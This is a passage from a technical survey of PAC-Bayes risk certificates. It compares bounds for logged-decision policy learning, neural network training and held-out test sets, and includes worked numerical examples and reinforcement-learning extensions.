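The correction matters more for logged decisions, because converting the result back to the cost scale multiplies the error by $1/\tau$. In the ten-action example, the Catoni bound was −0.319 at 500 nats. With $\delta=0.04$ and $\delta'=0.01$, it loosens to −0.305 with 150,000 draws and to −0.17 with 1,000.

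Linear Gaussian policies don't need the correction if numerical integration replaces random draws, since it can compute a smooth one-dimensional integral almost exactly. In the three-film example, 17 evenly spaced points between −4 and 4 give 0.634, while 32 random draws would leave a standard error of 0.05. Sakhi and colleagues use 32 random draws and describe no correction. The effect on their results is probably small. If each visit has its own draws, the errors mostly cancel over the log, and with ten actions and 57,000 visits the standard error of the estimated risk is at most 0.004. On their smallest dataset, which has 101 actions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.05, although most visits there probably have zero cost and so add no error.

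### Results on logged decisions

For their 2023 experiments, Sakhi and colleagues converted four labelled datasets into logs by letting a policy guess a label and recording only whether the guess was right.

| Dataset | Content | Logged visits | Actions | Weights in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | images of clothing | 57,000 | 10 | 7,840 |
| EMNIST-b | handwritten characters | 107,160 | 47 | 36,848 |
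| NUS-WIDE-128 | tagged photographs | 153,700 | 81 | 10,368 |
| Mediamill | annotated video | 29,444 | 101 | 12,120 |

The logging policy learned from 5% of each training set, with all the labels visible. A factor $\alpha$ then scaled its weights, so values near 0 gave an almost uniform policy and values near 1 a peaked one. The policy generated the log from the other 95%, and its weights became the centre of the prior. All certificates used $\delta=0.05$ and $\tau=1/K$.

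The McAllester form did not guarantee an improvement over the logging policy for any dataset or any $\alpha$. The Catoni form usually did, but failed on FashionMNIST and EMNIST-b when the logging policy was peaked. The Bernstein-type bound with $\xi=-1/2$ guaranteed an improvement in every setting. Sakhi and colleagues also evaluated the learned policies on test data with true labels, and the bound with the best guarantee reliably produced the policy with the lowest true risk.

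In another experiment on FashionMNIST and Mediamill, the logging policy acted two, four or eight times on each context instead of once. Only the Bernstein-type bound covers this case. More repeats improved both the guarantee and the trained policy.

The method has no penalty weight to tune, but Sakhi and colleagues still made choices that affect these results, including the clipping level, the prior width, the optimiser's settings, the features and a small penalty on the logging policy's weights. They explain that the penalty on the weights keeps the logging policy from becoming almost deterministic, which would make importance weighting inefficient. A real service's logging policy may be less random. The 5% also matters, because its 1,549 to 8,089 fully labelled examples were used to set the prior's centre. A new service would have no equivalent starting point, because it has no working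 policy yet.

The 2024 paper by Sakhi and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer bounds. It replaced Mediamill with MNIST and used five values of $\alpha$ and ten random seeds, which makes 200 scenarios. All the bounds used linear Gaussian policies and a union bound over 100 values of $\lambda$. The paper reports improvement as a share of what was possible, $(R(\pi_0)-x)/(R(\pi_0)+1)$, where $x$ is either the certificate or the true risk of the learned policy. If the logging policy has a risk of −0.30, a guaranteed share of 26% means a certificate of −0.48. Sakhi and colleagues give these averages:

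| Weighting in the bound | Guaranteed improvement | Achieved improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 7.78% | 29.44% |
| Clipping | 14.48% | 28.13% |
| Clipping with control variate $\xi=-1/2$ | 21.28% | 33.64% |
| Implicit exploration | 24.74% | 36.70% |
| Logarithmic smoothing, linearised | 26.31% | 36.76% |

Logarithmic smoothing gave the strongest guarantee and the best policies, but its policies were only negligibly better than those from implicit exploration. The two methods shrink importance weights by similar amounts, so they train on nearly the same objective, and the tighter bound mainly improves the guarantee. The table also qualifies the 2023 finding that tighter bounds give better policies, because exponential smoothing had by far the weakest guarantee but produced slightly better policies than clipping.

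### Surrogate losses

A policy with a formula for $\pi_Q(a\mid x)$ can be trained on the same quantity that the certificate uses, but a neural network usually can't. A network with fixed weights is either right or wrong on each image, and a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the result, so the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere. The standard remedy is to train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the error count.

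Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), use the cross-entropy $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the network's output gives to the correct label. This is always at least $1-q$, the chance of an error when the network draws its answer from its output probabilities. But cross-entropy has no maximum, and the bounds require losses between 0 and 1. The paper therefore keeps $q$ above a floor $q_{\min}$ and divides the loss by $\ln(1/q_{\min})$.

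Dividing the surrogate loss breaks its link to the error rate. With a probability floor of 0.0001, the divisor is 9.2, and an image whose correct label has probability 0.5 has a surrogate loss of 0.075 instead of at least 0.5. Errors then have too little weight relative to the divergence, so training keeps the policy too close to the prior. The certificate is still valid because the last step computes it from the real error count, but training has minimised a different quantity.

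Policy learning has a similar problem. London and Sandler replace the policy's probability $\pi$ with $1+\ln\pi$, which makes the objective convex. Since $\pi \ge 1+\ln\pi$, the result is an upper limit on the estimated cost. The substitution is accurate for probabilities near 1 and very poor for small ones. At $\pi=0.1$, $1+\ln\pi$ is −1.3, so a visit that should lower the estimated cost by a tenth of its weight raises it by 1.3 times that weight. Training then favours policies that give some probability to every film that ever succeeded.

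### Conditionally Gaussian training

The zero gradient comes from how we estimate the error. The actual probability that a randomised network misclassifies an image changes smoothly with the means and standard deviations of its weights. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) approximates this probability by treating the outputs of a very wide network with one hidden layer as Gaussian. This approach takes too much computation for deep networks.

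Clerico and colleagues avoid the width requirement. Their network can have any number of layers, provided the weights of the last one are independent Gaussians. At each training step, they draw the weights of all the earlier layers and run the image through them. Given the output of those layers, the final scores are exactly Gaussian, and the probability of the correct label is the same kind of integral as for a linear Gaussian policy, with the last hidden layer's output in place of $\phi(x)$. The gradient reaches the earlier layers through this output and is correct on average when the bound is linear in the empirical error. The inverted kl bound is not linear, but its slope varied by only about 0.8% either way over the range of errors that random draws produced.

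They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer network, 60,000 training images and a prior chosen without data. All the certificates hold with probability at least 0.965.

| Bound minimised | Surrogate: empirical error | Surrogate: certificate | Direct: empirical error | Direct: certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker form | 0.067 | 0.192 | 0.047 | 0.145 |
| PAC-Bayes-λ | 0.064 | 0.161 | 0.028 | 0.135 |
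| Quadratic form | 0.062 | 0.159 | 0.040 | 0.138 |
| Inverted kl | 0.044 | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.136 |

Direct training gave a lower certificate for every objective. With the Pinsker form, the surrogate-trained network ended training about 1,900 nats from its prior and the directly trained one about 2,900, which fits the explanation that the surrogate penalises errors too little. The choice of objective matters much less without the surrogate.

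The best certificate that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for this network was 0.217. Ordinary surrogate training with the inverted kl bound already reached 0.150, so removing the surrogate accounts for only a small part of the improvement to 0.135. Clerico and colleagues chose the prior's initial variance by comparing final bounds, but their formula includes no union bound for that choice. A union bound over a few candidate variances would add one or two nats to about 4,000, which would have a negligible effect on the certificate.

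The same technique should work for decisions. The importance-weighted estimate is linear in the policy's probabilities, so a service could replace its fixed features with a network and learn the network's weights too. Sakhi and colleagues mention learned features as a natural extension but do not test them.

### From the first non-vacuous bounds to learned priors

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) made training networks on a PAC-Bayes bound a serious option with *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They used stochastic gradient descent to train networks with millions of parameters on a two-class version of MNIST. They then used the trained weights as the starting point for a Gaussian posterior and minimised the Pinsker form of the bound with a logistic surrogate loss. They hypothesised that gradient descent finds good solutions only in large regions of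 similarly good ones. If so, a wide posterior can cover such a region without many errors, which keeps the divergence small.

Dziugaite and Roy's certificates were between 16% and 22%, compared with about 3% for a bound computed on held-out images. Though loose, they were the first non-vacuous certificates for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy had no good way to guess the prior's width, so they treated it as continuous during training, then rounded it to a grid and took a union bound over the grid.

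Learning the prior's centre from part of the data lowers the certificates much further. Using half of MNIST to train the prior, Clerico and colleagues reached a certificate of 0.0144, compared with 0.0155 for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Clerico and colleagues' best certificate was 0.160, from a 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70% of the images.

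However, training the posterior contributed little to these results. The MNIST prior had an error of 0.0108 on the images not used to train it, and training the posterior lowered this only to 0.0104. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, it lowered the error from 0.1930 to 0.1912. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) concludes that on tasks like CIFAR-10 the approach amounts to a more complicated train-test split.

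### Choosing by certificate or by held-out data

A service that trains on a bound can also use it to choose between trained policies. The obvious competitor is a method with the same structure and a weight chosen on a validation set. In Bayes by Backprop, which Charles Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, the objective is

$$\hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n},$$

and a validation set determines $\eta$. People often use the same validation set to choose the best model from the course of training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues replace this objective with bounds that have no weight to tune on held-out data, and report comparable performance on test images. They also obtain tighter certificates than training on the Pinsker form gives. Clerico and colleagues let the certificate choose the stopping time: they computed the bound after every pass through the data and kept the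 best pass.

In the most recent comparison, Lamb and colleagues held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training examples, adapted their language-model judges on the rest, and computed an ordinary bound on the held-out part. They compared this bound with a PAC-Bayes certificate computed on all the examples. At small held-out shares, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter on all four benchmarks, by up to 0.27 on Egida and 0.24 on OpenAI Moderation. The ordinary bound became tighter at a held-out share of about 10% on those two and about 1% on Aegis. On the fourth, BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 0.03 of each other. Someone who can spare a tenth of the examples therefore gains little or nothing from the PAC-Bayes certificate on these benchmarks. It helps most on the smaller ones, where holding out a tenth of the examples hurts training.

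*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) also obtains non-vacuous bounds from few examples. Its method adapts to a new task by merging existing models, which leaves few parameters to learn and so helps keep the divergence small.

The closest recent work on decisions is about treatment rules. Ishikawa and Tamano choose a posterior automatically from a grid of candidates, and their guarantee applies to the one chosen because it holds for every posterior at once. They also subtract an allowance from each patient's reward before training. If the allowance has to be learned, they learn it from separate patients, so some data must still be set aside. The two guarantees then hold together with probability at least the product of their confidence levels, or about 90% if each is 95%.

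The experiments on logged decisions don't compare training on the bound with tuning a policy's penalty on held-out visits. The 2023 paper by Sakhi and colleagues compares bounds with one another, and the 2024 paper deliberately considers only methods that come with a guarantee. So nobody has measured on those datasets how much true performance a service gains or loses by training on the bound instead of tuning.

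## How tight the bounds are, and how they compare with a held-out test set

The main alternative to a PAC-Bayes certificate is a held-out test set. A service can train a policy on part of its data, evaluate it on the rest and compute an ordinary confidence bound.

### Two bounds for held-out cases

Suppose the service tries its trained policy on $m$ held-out cases and counts $k$ errors. Training never used those cases, so the bound needs no prior and no divergence term. If the policy's true risk is $p$, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The binomial tail bound is the largest $p$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer errors with probability at least $\delta$:

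$$\bar p = \sup\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}p^i(1-p)^{m-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

For yes-or-no losses, no other test-set bound is tighter than this one. It also applies to a randomised policy if the service draws a new rule for each held-out case and records whether that rule was wrong.

The Chernoff test-set bound also works for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

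$$\mathrm{kl}\big(k/m,\,p\big) \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The Chernoff bound replaces the binomial sum with the upper bound $e^{-m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m,\,p)}$. With no errors, this expression equals the sum, so the two bounds agree. For 300 cases and $\delta=0.05$, both give 0.010. With one or more errors, the Chernoff bound is looser.

### The worked example with 300 cases held out

The earlier example had 1,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.10 and $\delta=0.05$. Suppose the service now trains on 700 examples and holds out 300. With less training data, we assume a slightly higher error on the held-out examples, 36 out of 300, or 0.12.

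| Certificate | Value |
|---|---|
| Chernoff bound, 300 held-out cases | 0.171 |
| Binomial tail bound, 300 held-out cases | 0.155 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, all 1,000 examples, divergence of 10 nats | 0.164 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl, all 1,000 examples, divergence of 50 nats | 0.230 |

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is tighter than the Chernoff bound when the KL divergence between posterior and prior is below about 13 nats, but it is tighter than the binomial tail bound only below about 6 nats. The two test-set bounds differ this much because the Chernoff bound is more cautious than the 5% failure probability the service asked for. If the true risk equalled the Chernoff bound of 0.171, the service would see 36 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time.

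A good advance guess would help PAC-Bayes. The Catoni bound with $\beta=0.5$ gives 0.155 at 10 nats, which ties with the binomial tail.

The 13-nat figure also depends on the assumption that 300 more training examples lower the error from 0.12 to 0.10. If the error were 0.10 with or without them, PAC-Bayes-kl would beat the Chernoff bound only if the KL divergence were below 2.8 nats. If a service retrains on all 1,000 examples after computing the test-set certificate, the certificate does not cover the retrained policy.

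### How large a test set is a certificate worth?

The PAC-Bayes-kl and Chernoff bounds have the same form, so we can translate one into the other. At equal measured error, a PAC-Bayes-kl certificate is exactly as tight as a Chernoff bound on a test set of size

$$m_{\text{eq}} = \frac{n\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}.$$

In the example, $m_{\text{eq}}$ is 175 cases at a KL divergence of 10 nats and 52 at 50 nats. Clerico and colleagues trained a network on 60,000 images of digits with a data-free prior, and the posterior's KL divergence from that prior was about 4,000 nats. At $\delta=0.05$ that certificate is equivalent to a test set of about 45 images, less than 0.1% of the training data.

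Most of the tight certificates for deep networks use learned priors, and training the posterior then adds little to what the prior already captures. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) explain in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that this happens because a tight certificate needs a narrow prior, which keeps the posterior close to its starting point.

A held-out test set would have given tighter bounds than two of the MNIST certificates reported earlier. Dziugaite and colleagues certified an error of at most 0.031 for a network with a test error of 0.022, and a binomial tail bound on MNIST's 10,000 test images would have given about 0.025. The eight-stage recursion of Wu and colleagues gave a bound of 0.158 at a test error of 0.097, and the test images would have given about 0.102. The pattern was much the same for the language-model judges of Lamb and colleagues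 once a tenth of the examples could be held out.

The held-out test set does better in these comparisons when data are plentiful. The comparisons slightly overstate its advantage, because the 10,000 test images are extra data that the PAC-Bayes certificates did not use.

### Which steps lose how much

We can measure the slack in a certificate by adding the steps of the proof one at a time. The table does this for the same case, with 1,000 examples and an empirical risk of 0.10.

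| Bound | 10 nats | 50 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial tail, rule fixed in advance | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Chernoff, rule fixed in advance | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| With the divergence (not proved valid) | 0.155 | 0.224 |
| With $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ as well: PAC-Bayes-kl | 0.164 | 0.230 |
| Pinsker's inequality in place of exact inversion | 0.193 | 0.269 |

The last step loosens the bound unnecessarily, and a service avoids it by inverting the bound numerically. The logarithm matters less as the divergence grows, and at 50 nats most of the penalty comes from the divergence.

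Part of the divergence is a fair charge for searching among many rules. Another part comes from restricting the posterior to a convenient family such as Gaussians, and here the loss has an exact size. For a fixed $\beta$, with $Q^*$ the Gibbs posterior and $Z$ its normalising constant,

$$n\beta\,\hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = -\ln Z + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*).$$

Training minimises the left side, so a Gaussian posterior $Q$ exceeds the minimum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$ nats. To estimate this excess for a neural network, *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) draws samples from the Gibbs posterior by simulating a particle moving over the loss surface. The samples give the empirical risk directly, but their divergence from the prior depends on the unknown $Z$. The paper uses the same identity with a Gaussian reference distribution to get an upper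 limit on $-\ln Z$. The resulting limit on the divergence holds if the samples are not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the reference is.

The KL divergence may also be the wrong measure of distance. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) proves a bound whose penalty grows like $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}\cdot\mathrm{TV}/n}$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ give to the same set of rules. For the 80/20 posterior and the 50/50 prior, TV is 0.3. It never exceeds 1 and is close to 1 when the posterior is far from the prior, so the gain is largest when the posterior has barely moved. The bound also has large constants. With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the terms that do not involve the distance add up to 0.148, against 0.060 for the square-root bound.

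Importance weights further loosen bounds computed from logged decisions. The service can measure this effect directly by turning a labelled dataset into a log and computing the bound from both the log and the full labels. In the ten-action example with 50,000 visits and 500 nats, the bound is −0.32 with importance weights and would be −0.53 if the service knew every visitor's reaction to every film. The weights make the penalty four times as large.

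### No comparison function does better

The general theorem of Germain and colleagues gives a bound for any convex comparison function $\Delta$. Foong and colleagues prove that changing $\Delta$ can tighten the PAC-Bayes-kl bound only slightly. For a given dataset and posterior, no $\Delta$ gives a lower value than the Catoni bound with the best $\beta$ for that dataset, which, as shown earlier, equals the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its $\ln(2\sqrt n)$ term.

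They prove it with convex conjugates, but a supporting line gives the same result more briefly. Fix an empirical risk $q$ and a candidate true risk $p$. Since $\Delta$ is convex, some straight line touches it from below at $q$, so for some slope $s$ and every number of errors $k$,

$$n\Delta(k/n,\,p) \ge n\Delta(q,p) + s\,(k-nq).$$

The factor $I_\Delta(n)$ is the largest exponential moment over all true risks, so it is at least the moment at this $p$. Putting the line into the moment gives

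$$I_\Delta(n) \;\ge\; e^{n\Delta(q,p)}\left[e^{-sq}\,(1-p+pe^{s})\right]^n.$$

The logarithm of the bracket is minus Catoni's comparison function, $F_\beta(p)-\beta q$, at $\beta=-s$. None of Catoni's comparisons exceeds $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$, so the bracket is at least $e^{-\mathrm{kl}(q,p)}$, and

$$\Delta(q,p) \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}(q,p) + \frac{\ln I_\Delta(n)}{n}.$$

Suppose the kl bound without its logarithm does not exclude a risk $p$, so that $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) \le [\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)]/n$. By the last inequality, $\Delta(q,p) \le [\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(I_\Delta(n)/\delta)]/n$, so the bound built from $\Delta$ does not exclude $p$ either.

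The inequality holds for each dataset, so it also holds on average, and no $\Delta$ that a service chooses before seeing the data can give a lower average bound than the log-free kl expression. In the worked example, PAC-Bayes-kl gives 0.164 and the log-free expression gives 0.155, so a different $\Delta$ could lower that certificate by at most 0.009.

It also means that no $\Delta$ can match the best test-set bound. If the service learns nothing, the posterior equals the prior and the log-free expression becomes the Chernoff bound, which is 0.125 in the table above, while the binomial tail gives 0.117. Closing that gap would require a different proof.

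A Catoni bound with one fixed $\beta$ can do much worse than the average limit when the divergence varies from dataset to dataset. Foong and colleagues work out a case with 30 examples, $\delta=0.1$ and an empirical risk of exactly one half, in which the divergence is 1 nat half the time and 100 nats otherwise. The best single $\beta$ gives an average bound of 0.943. PAC-Bayes-kl gives about 0.887 and the log-free expression 0.861. (The paper prints 0.836 for PAC-Bayes-kl, which cannot be right because it is below the limit that the paper's own formula gives.)

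Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, extend the result to unbounded losses. If the loss's exponential moments are bounded by those of a known family of distributions, the best comparison function is that family's Cramér function, which describes how fast the probability of a large deviation shrinks. For 0-1 losses this is kl again, and for losses with Gaussian tails it is the squared difference divided by $2\sigma^2$. For high-probability bounds, they prove its optimality only up to a logarithmic term.

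### Thirty to sixty examples

Holding out a test set should work worst when data are scarce, because the learner badly needs every case. Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound could get on small datasets if everything about it were tuned.

Each task was to separate two classes of points on a line, with labels given by the sign of a random smooth curve. A dataset had either 30 or 60 points. For each bound, a neural network was trained on 80,000 such tasks to turn a dataset into a Gaussian posterior over classifiers, with the bound's average value as the training objective. The network also learned the prior, which could depend on part of the dataset, and in some versions it learned the comparison function too. The learners were then tested on 1,024 new tasks, with $\delta=0.1$. Real services don't have 80,000 similar tasks to train on, so the results show how tight the bounds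 can be in principle.

The learned comparison function, the Catoni bound and the log-free expression gave nearly identical averages, so the choice of $\Delta$ accounted for almost none of the slack on these tasks. PAC-Bayes-kl, which has no parameters to adapt, was the loosest. With 40% of the data used for the prior, the Catoni bound and the learned function were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound was at any split.

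The binomial tail bound gave the tightest certificate overall, with 40% of the points used for training and 60% for testing. The binomial tail and Chernoff test-set bounds differ a lot at this scale. With 30 points, 18 are left for testing, and one error among them gives a bound of 0.20 by the binomial tail and 0.24 by Chernoff.

But at the 40% split, the policy with the tightest certificate had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayes learner, which had used all the points. Holding data out therefore suits someone who must show a regulator the lowest possible risk bound, but not someone who wants the fewest errors. The tasks were one-dimensional and the posteriors Gaussian, so the factor of two may not carry over to realistic problems. John Langford found in 2005 that test-set bounds gave better guarantees than PAC-Bayes bounds on real datasets of about 145 examples.

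### Can the logarithm go?

Langford asked in a 2002 thesis whether the extra logarithm in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound could be removed, and the question is still open for a general posterior. Tightening Maurer's limit on the moment would gain little. For 1,000 examples, the exact moment is about 40 and Maurer's formula gives 63, so using the exact value saves 0.45 nats.

Several special cases do have an answer. One is a posterior with all its weight on a single rule $d$ from a countable set. A union bound over Chernoff bounds, with the failure probability split in proportion to the prior, gives the Occam bound:

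$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_n(d),\,R(d)\big) \le \frac{\ln(1/P(d)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound is PAC-Bayes-kl without the logarithmic term. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* includes its proof as an exercise, with a warning to prove it directly because relaxing the PAC-Bayes bound would leave that term in. In the worked example, where $\ln(1/P(d))=10$, the Occam bound is 0.155. Using the binomial tail instead of Chernoff lowers it to 0.150.

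The Occam bound can also be tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl for some posteriors that spread their weight over several rules. Suppose the prior is uniform over $M$ rules. The Occam bound then holds for all of them at once with $\ln M$ in the numerator, and by convexity it holds for any mixture of them. PAC-Bayes-kl replaces $\ln M$ with $\ln M - H(Q) + \ln(2\sqrt n)$, where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the posterior $Q$. The Occam bound is therefore tighter whenever the posterior spreads over fewer than roughly $2\sqrt n$ rules, which is 63 for 1,000 examples.

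Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, derive the Occam bound from the data processing inequality, under which processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. A sample is bad for a rule if the rule's empirical and true risks differ by more than the Chernoff bound allows. For a rule drawn from the prior without looking at the data, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The processing reduces each pair of sample and rule to whether the sample is bad for the rule. The inequality then uses the learned rule's divergence from the prior to limit how far the probability of a bad sample can rise above $\delta$. With a uniform prior over $M$ rules and the strictest of the divergences they consider, the probability is at most $M\delta$, which is the union bound.

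In tests on 50 linear classifiers with 100 to 1,600 examples, the best of the bounds was tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl applied to a single rule. These bounds remove the logarithm but lose most of what makes PAC-Bayes useful. They cover only single rules in a finite set, and with an uneven prior, the bound for every rule depends on the smallest prior probability in the set. A service therefore gains nothing by giving more prior probability to the rules it expects to do well. The Occam bound avoids this problem because it uses each rule's own prior probability.

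Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026) develop the same inequality further in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*. Their PAC-Bayes bound covers unbounded losses with Gaussian-like tails and uses a different divergence to measure the distance from the prior. It does not settle Langford's question, and they say that numerical study is still needed to find out how tight their bounds are for practical algorithms.

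The logarithm also disappears if the guarantee only has to hold on average over samples. Hellström and Guedj prove that version for the kl bound. The empirical risk and the divergence change from sample to sample, but their averages are fixed, so a single $\beta$ can be optimal for those averages. But a service with a single log of data needs the high-probability bound.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) both keep the logarithmic term to get a Catoni bound that holds for all parameter values at once. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (October 2026) still starts from the standard bound with $\ln(2\sqrt n)$.

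Foong and colleagues found some numerical evidence that the log term might be removable. When they had a neural network learn $\Delta$ for a few random mixtures of risk and divergence, the average bound came very close to the log-free value. The optimisation worked less well on harder mixtures, which might mean that no suitable $\Delta$ exists or only that the search was poor. Removing the log term would help with 30 examples, but for a network trained on 60,000 images and 4,000 nats from its prior, it would reduce the total by only 6.2 nats.

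### The prior has to contain good rules

Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that the tightest possible certificate depends only on how much prior probability lies at each level of empirical risk. This holds for every bound that depends on the posterior only through its empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, including the Catoni and PAC-Bayes-kl bounds. Within each group of rules that have the same empirical risk, any posterior's weight can be redistributed in proportion to the prior. This leaves the empirical risk unchanged and cannot raise the divergence, so the bound cannot get worse. Similarities between rules and the way the network computes its answers therefore matter only through their effect on the distribution of empirical risk under the prior.

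The average risk under the prior is a poor guide to how low the bound will be. One example uses 500 data points and two rules, one perfect on the data and one wrong half the time. A uniform prior has an average risk of 0.25, and the Hoeffding-based bound with $\lambda=100$ certifies a risk of at most 0.062 for the Gibbs posterior. A prior with all its weight on a single rule with risk 0.10 has a lower average risk, but its bound is 0.155 because the posterior can't shift weight to a better rule.

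A prior can give good rules very little probability and still allow a tight bound. With 60,000 examples, a prior probability of $e^{-1203}$ on rules with no training errors is enough for a PAC-Bayes-kl certificate of 2%. Data-free priors over the weights of large networks apparently give such rules even less probability, or at least no method has found posteriors that exploit it. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that when the prior is learned, much of the explanation for why a network does well lies in the prior, which the bound does not explain. Their theorem does not cover bounds that use the variance of the losses, such as the Bernstein-type bound for logged decisions.

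### Easy tasks with no useful bound

Some impossibility results concern tasks that are easy to learn. The best-known one, in *A limitation of the PAC-Bayes framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020), concerns finding a threshold on a line that separates positive examples from negative ones. A simple algorithm learns this task to any accuracy from a modest number of examples, whatever the population. Livni and Moran prove that for any algorithm that learns it, there is a population on which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

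Intuitively, a prior fixed in advance must give almost no probability to some intervals of the line, because the line contains infinitely many separate ones. If the whole population lies inside such an interval, a good threshold must lie there too, so the posterior's divergence from the prior is very large.

The theorem applies only to a line with unlimited precision. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{32}$ thresholds, and a posterior that picks any one of them has a KL divergence of 22.2 nats from a uniform prior. With 1,000 examples and no errors, PAC-Bayes-kl then certifies a risk of at most 0.029, whatever the population. The argument also doesn't apply to a prior learned from part of the sample. If the service finds a threshold on 500 examples, uses it as both prior and posterior, and makes one error on the other 500, the bound is 0.020.

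*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) proves that the classical PAC-Bayes bound cannot reproduce the known rates for gradient descent on convex problems, where direct analysis already shows that the algorithm does well on new data. The proof uses a worst-case problem whose number of parameters grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it does not predict how loose the bound will be on an ordinary problem.

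*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) covers any estimate of the true risk that uses only the training sample and the learned rule, not just PAC-Bayes bounds. When the set of rules is rich enough compared with the sample, every such estimate is off by a fixed margin on some populations. Suppose there are a million kinds of visitor, the log contains a thousand of them, and the learned rule fits all thousand. In one population the rule is also right about every other visitor. In another, it does no better than a coin flip on the unseen visitors. Both populations produce this log with the same probability, and the estimate is the same for both. Since the true risks are 0 and about one half, the estimate must be wrong by at least about 0.25 for one of them.

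A PAC-Bayes bound is valid in both populations because it is only an upper limit, but it cannot be tight in both. It will be tight in the first if the prior, chosen before anyone saw the log, favoured rules like the learned one. A test set distinguishes the two populations without a prior because it contains visitors whose data were not used to learn the rule.

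## Policies that act over many steps, and data that depend on earlier policies

Most of the bounds so far assume that each visit is an independent draw from one population and that one fixed policy served every visitor. Both assumptions fail for a service that picks a film every evening for the same subscriber and retrains its policy every week.

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions of this kind. At each step the policy sees a state, such as what the subscriber has watched so far, and chooses an action. The action brings a cost, and the next state depends on both the current state and the action. An episode is one run of $H$ steps, and a policy's risk is now the expected discounted cost of an episode,

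$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h-1}c_h\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. If each cost is between −1 and 0, $\gamma = 0.99$ and there are 500 steps, the risk lies between −99.3 and 0.

### Dependent steps and multiplied weights

If the service logs 100 subscribers for 500 evenings each, it has 50,000 decisions. If each subscriber's taste never changed, we would learn little more about the population from those decisions than from 100 single visits. A bound that used 50,000 as its sample size would be far too tight.

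Importance weights also vary much more over many steps, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights at its steps. Suppose the logging policy picks one of two films at random, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.6. Each step's weight is 1.2 or 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04. Over a whole episode, that average grows to 1.5 after 10 steps, 51 after 100 and 330 million after 500. PAC-Bayes proofs work with deterministic rules, whose weights vary even more. A rule's weight doubles at every step where it picks the logged film and drops to zero at the first disagreement, so after 20 steps it is either 0 or about a million.

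### Whole episodes and environments as examples

The simplest remedy is to count episodes instead of steps. Different subscribers' episodes are independent, so the service can divide each episode's discounted cost by 99.3 and apply the earlier bounds, with $n$ as the number of episodes. This needs no assumption about what happens inside an episode, but the 50,000 decisions count as only 100 examples.

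Counting episodes works best when someone can replay each one under any policy, because this avoids importance weights. Roboticists can often do this in a simulator. Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors did so in PAC-Bayes control, first presented in 2018. Their independent examples were whole environments, such as rooms with obstacles in different places. They ran each candidate policy in every training environment, and the bound limits the expected cost in a new environment from the same distribution. They minimised the bound itself, by convex optimisation for finite sets of policies and by gradient descent for neural networks.

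In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) use sequences of random disturbances as the examples. They assume that the designer knows the system's dynamics. Since the recorded disturbances do not depend on the controller, the designer can simulate any controller on them. They squash the cost of each run into the range from 0 to 1 and bound the cost of a single controller drawn from the posterior. Minimising the bound's average over such draws gives the Gibbs posterior. They fix its parameter in advance at $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln(1/\delta)}$ and approximate the posterior numerically.

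In the main test, two simulated robots had to pass through a narrow gap without colliding. Their controllers had about 900 parameters and were trained on 32 disturbance sequences.

| Controller (same network type) | Training cost | Test cost | Test runs with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises average cost only | 0.087 | 0.092 | 5.3% |
| Drawn from the approximate Gibbs posterior | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.7% |

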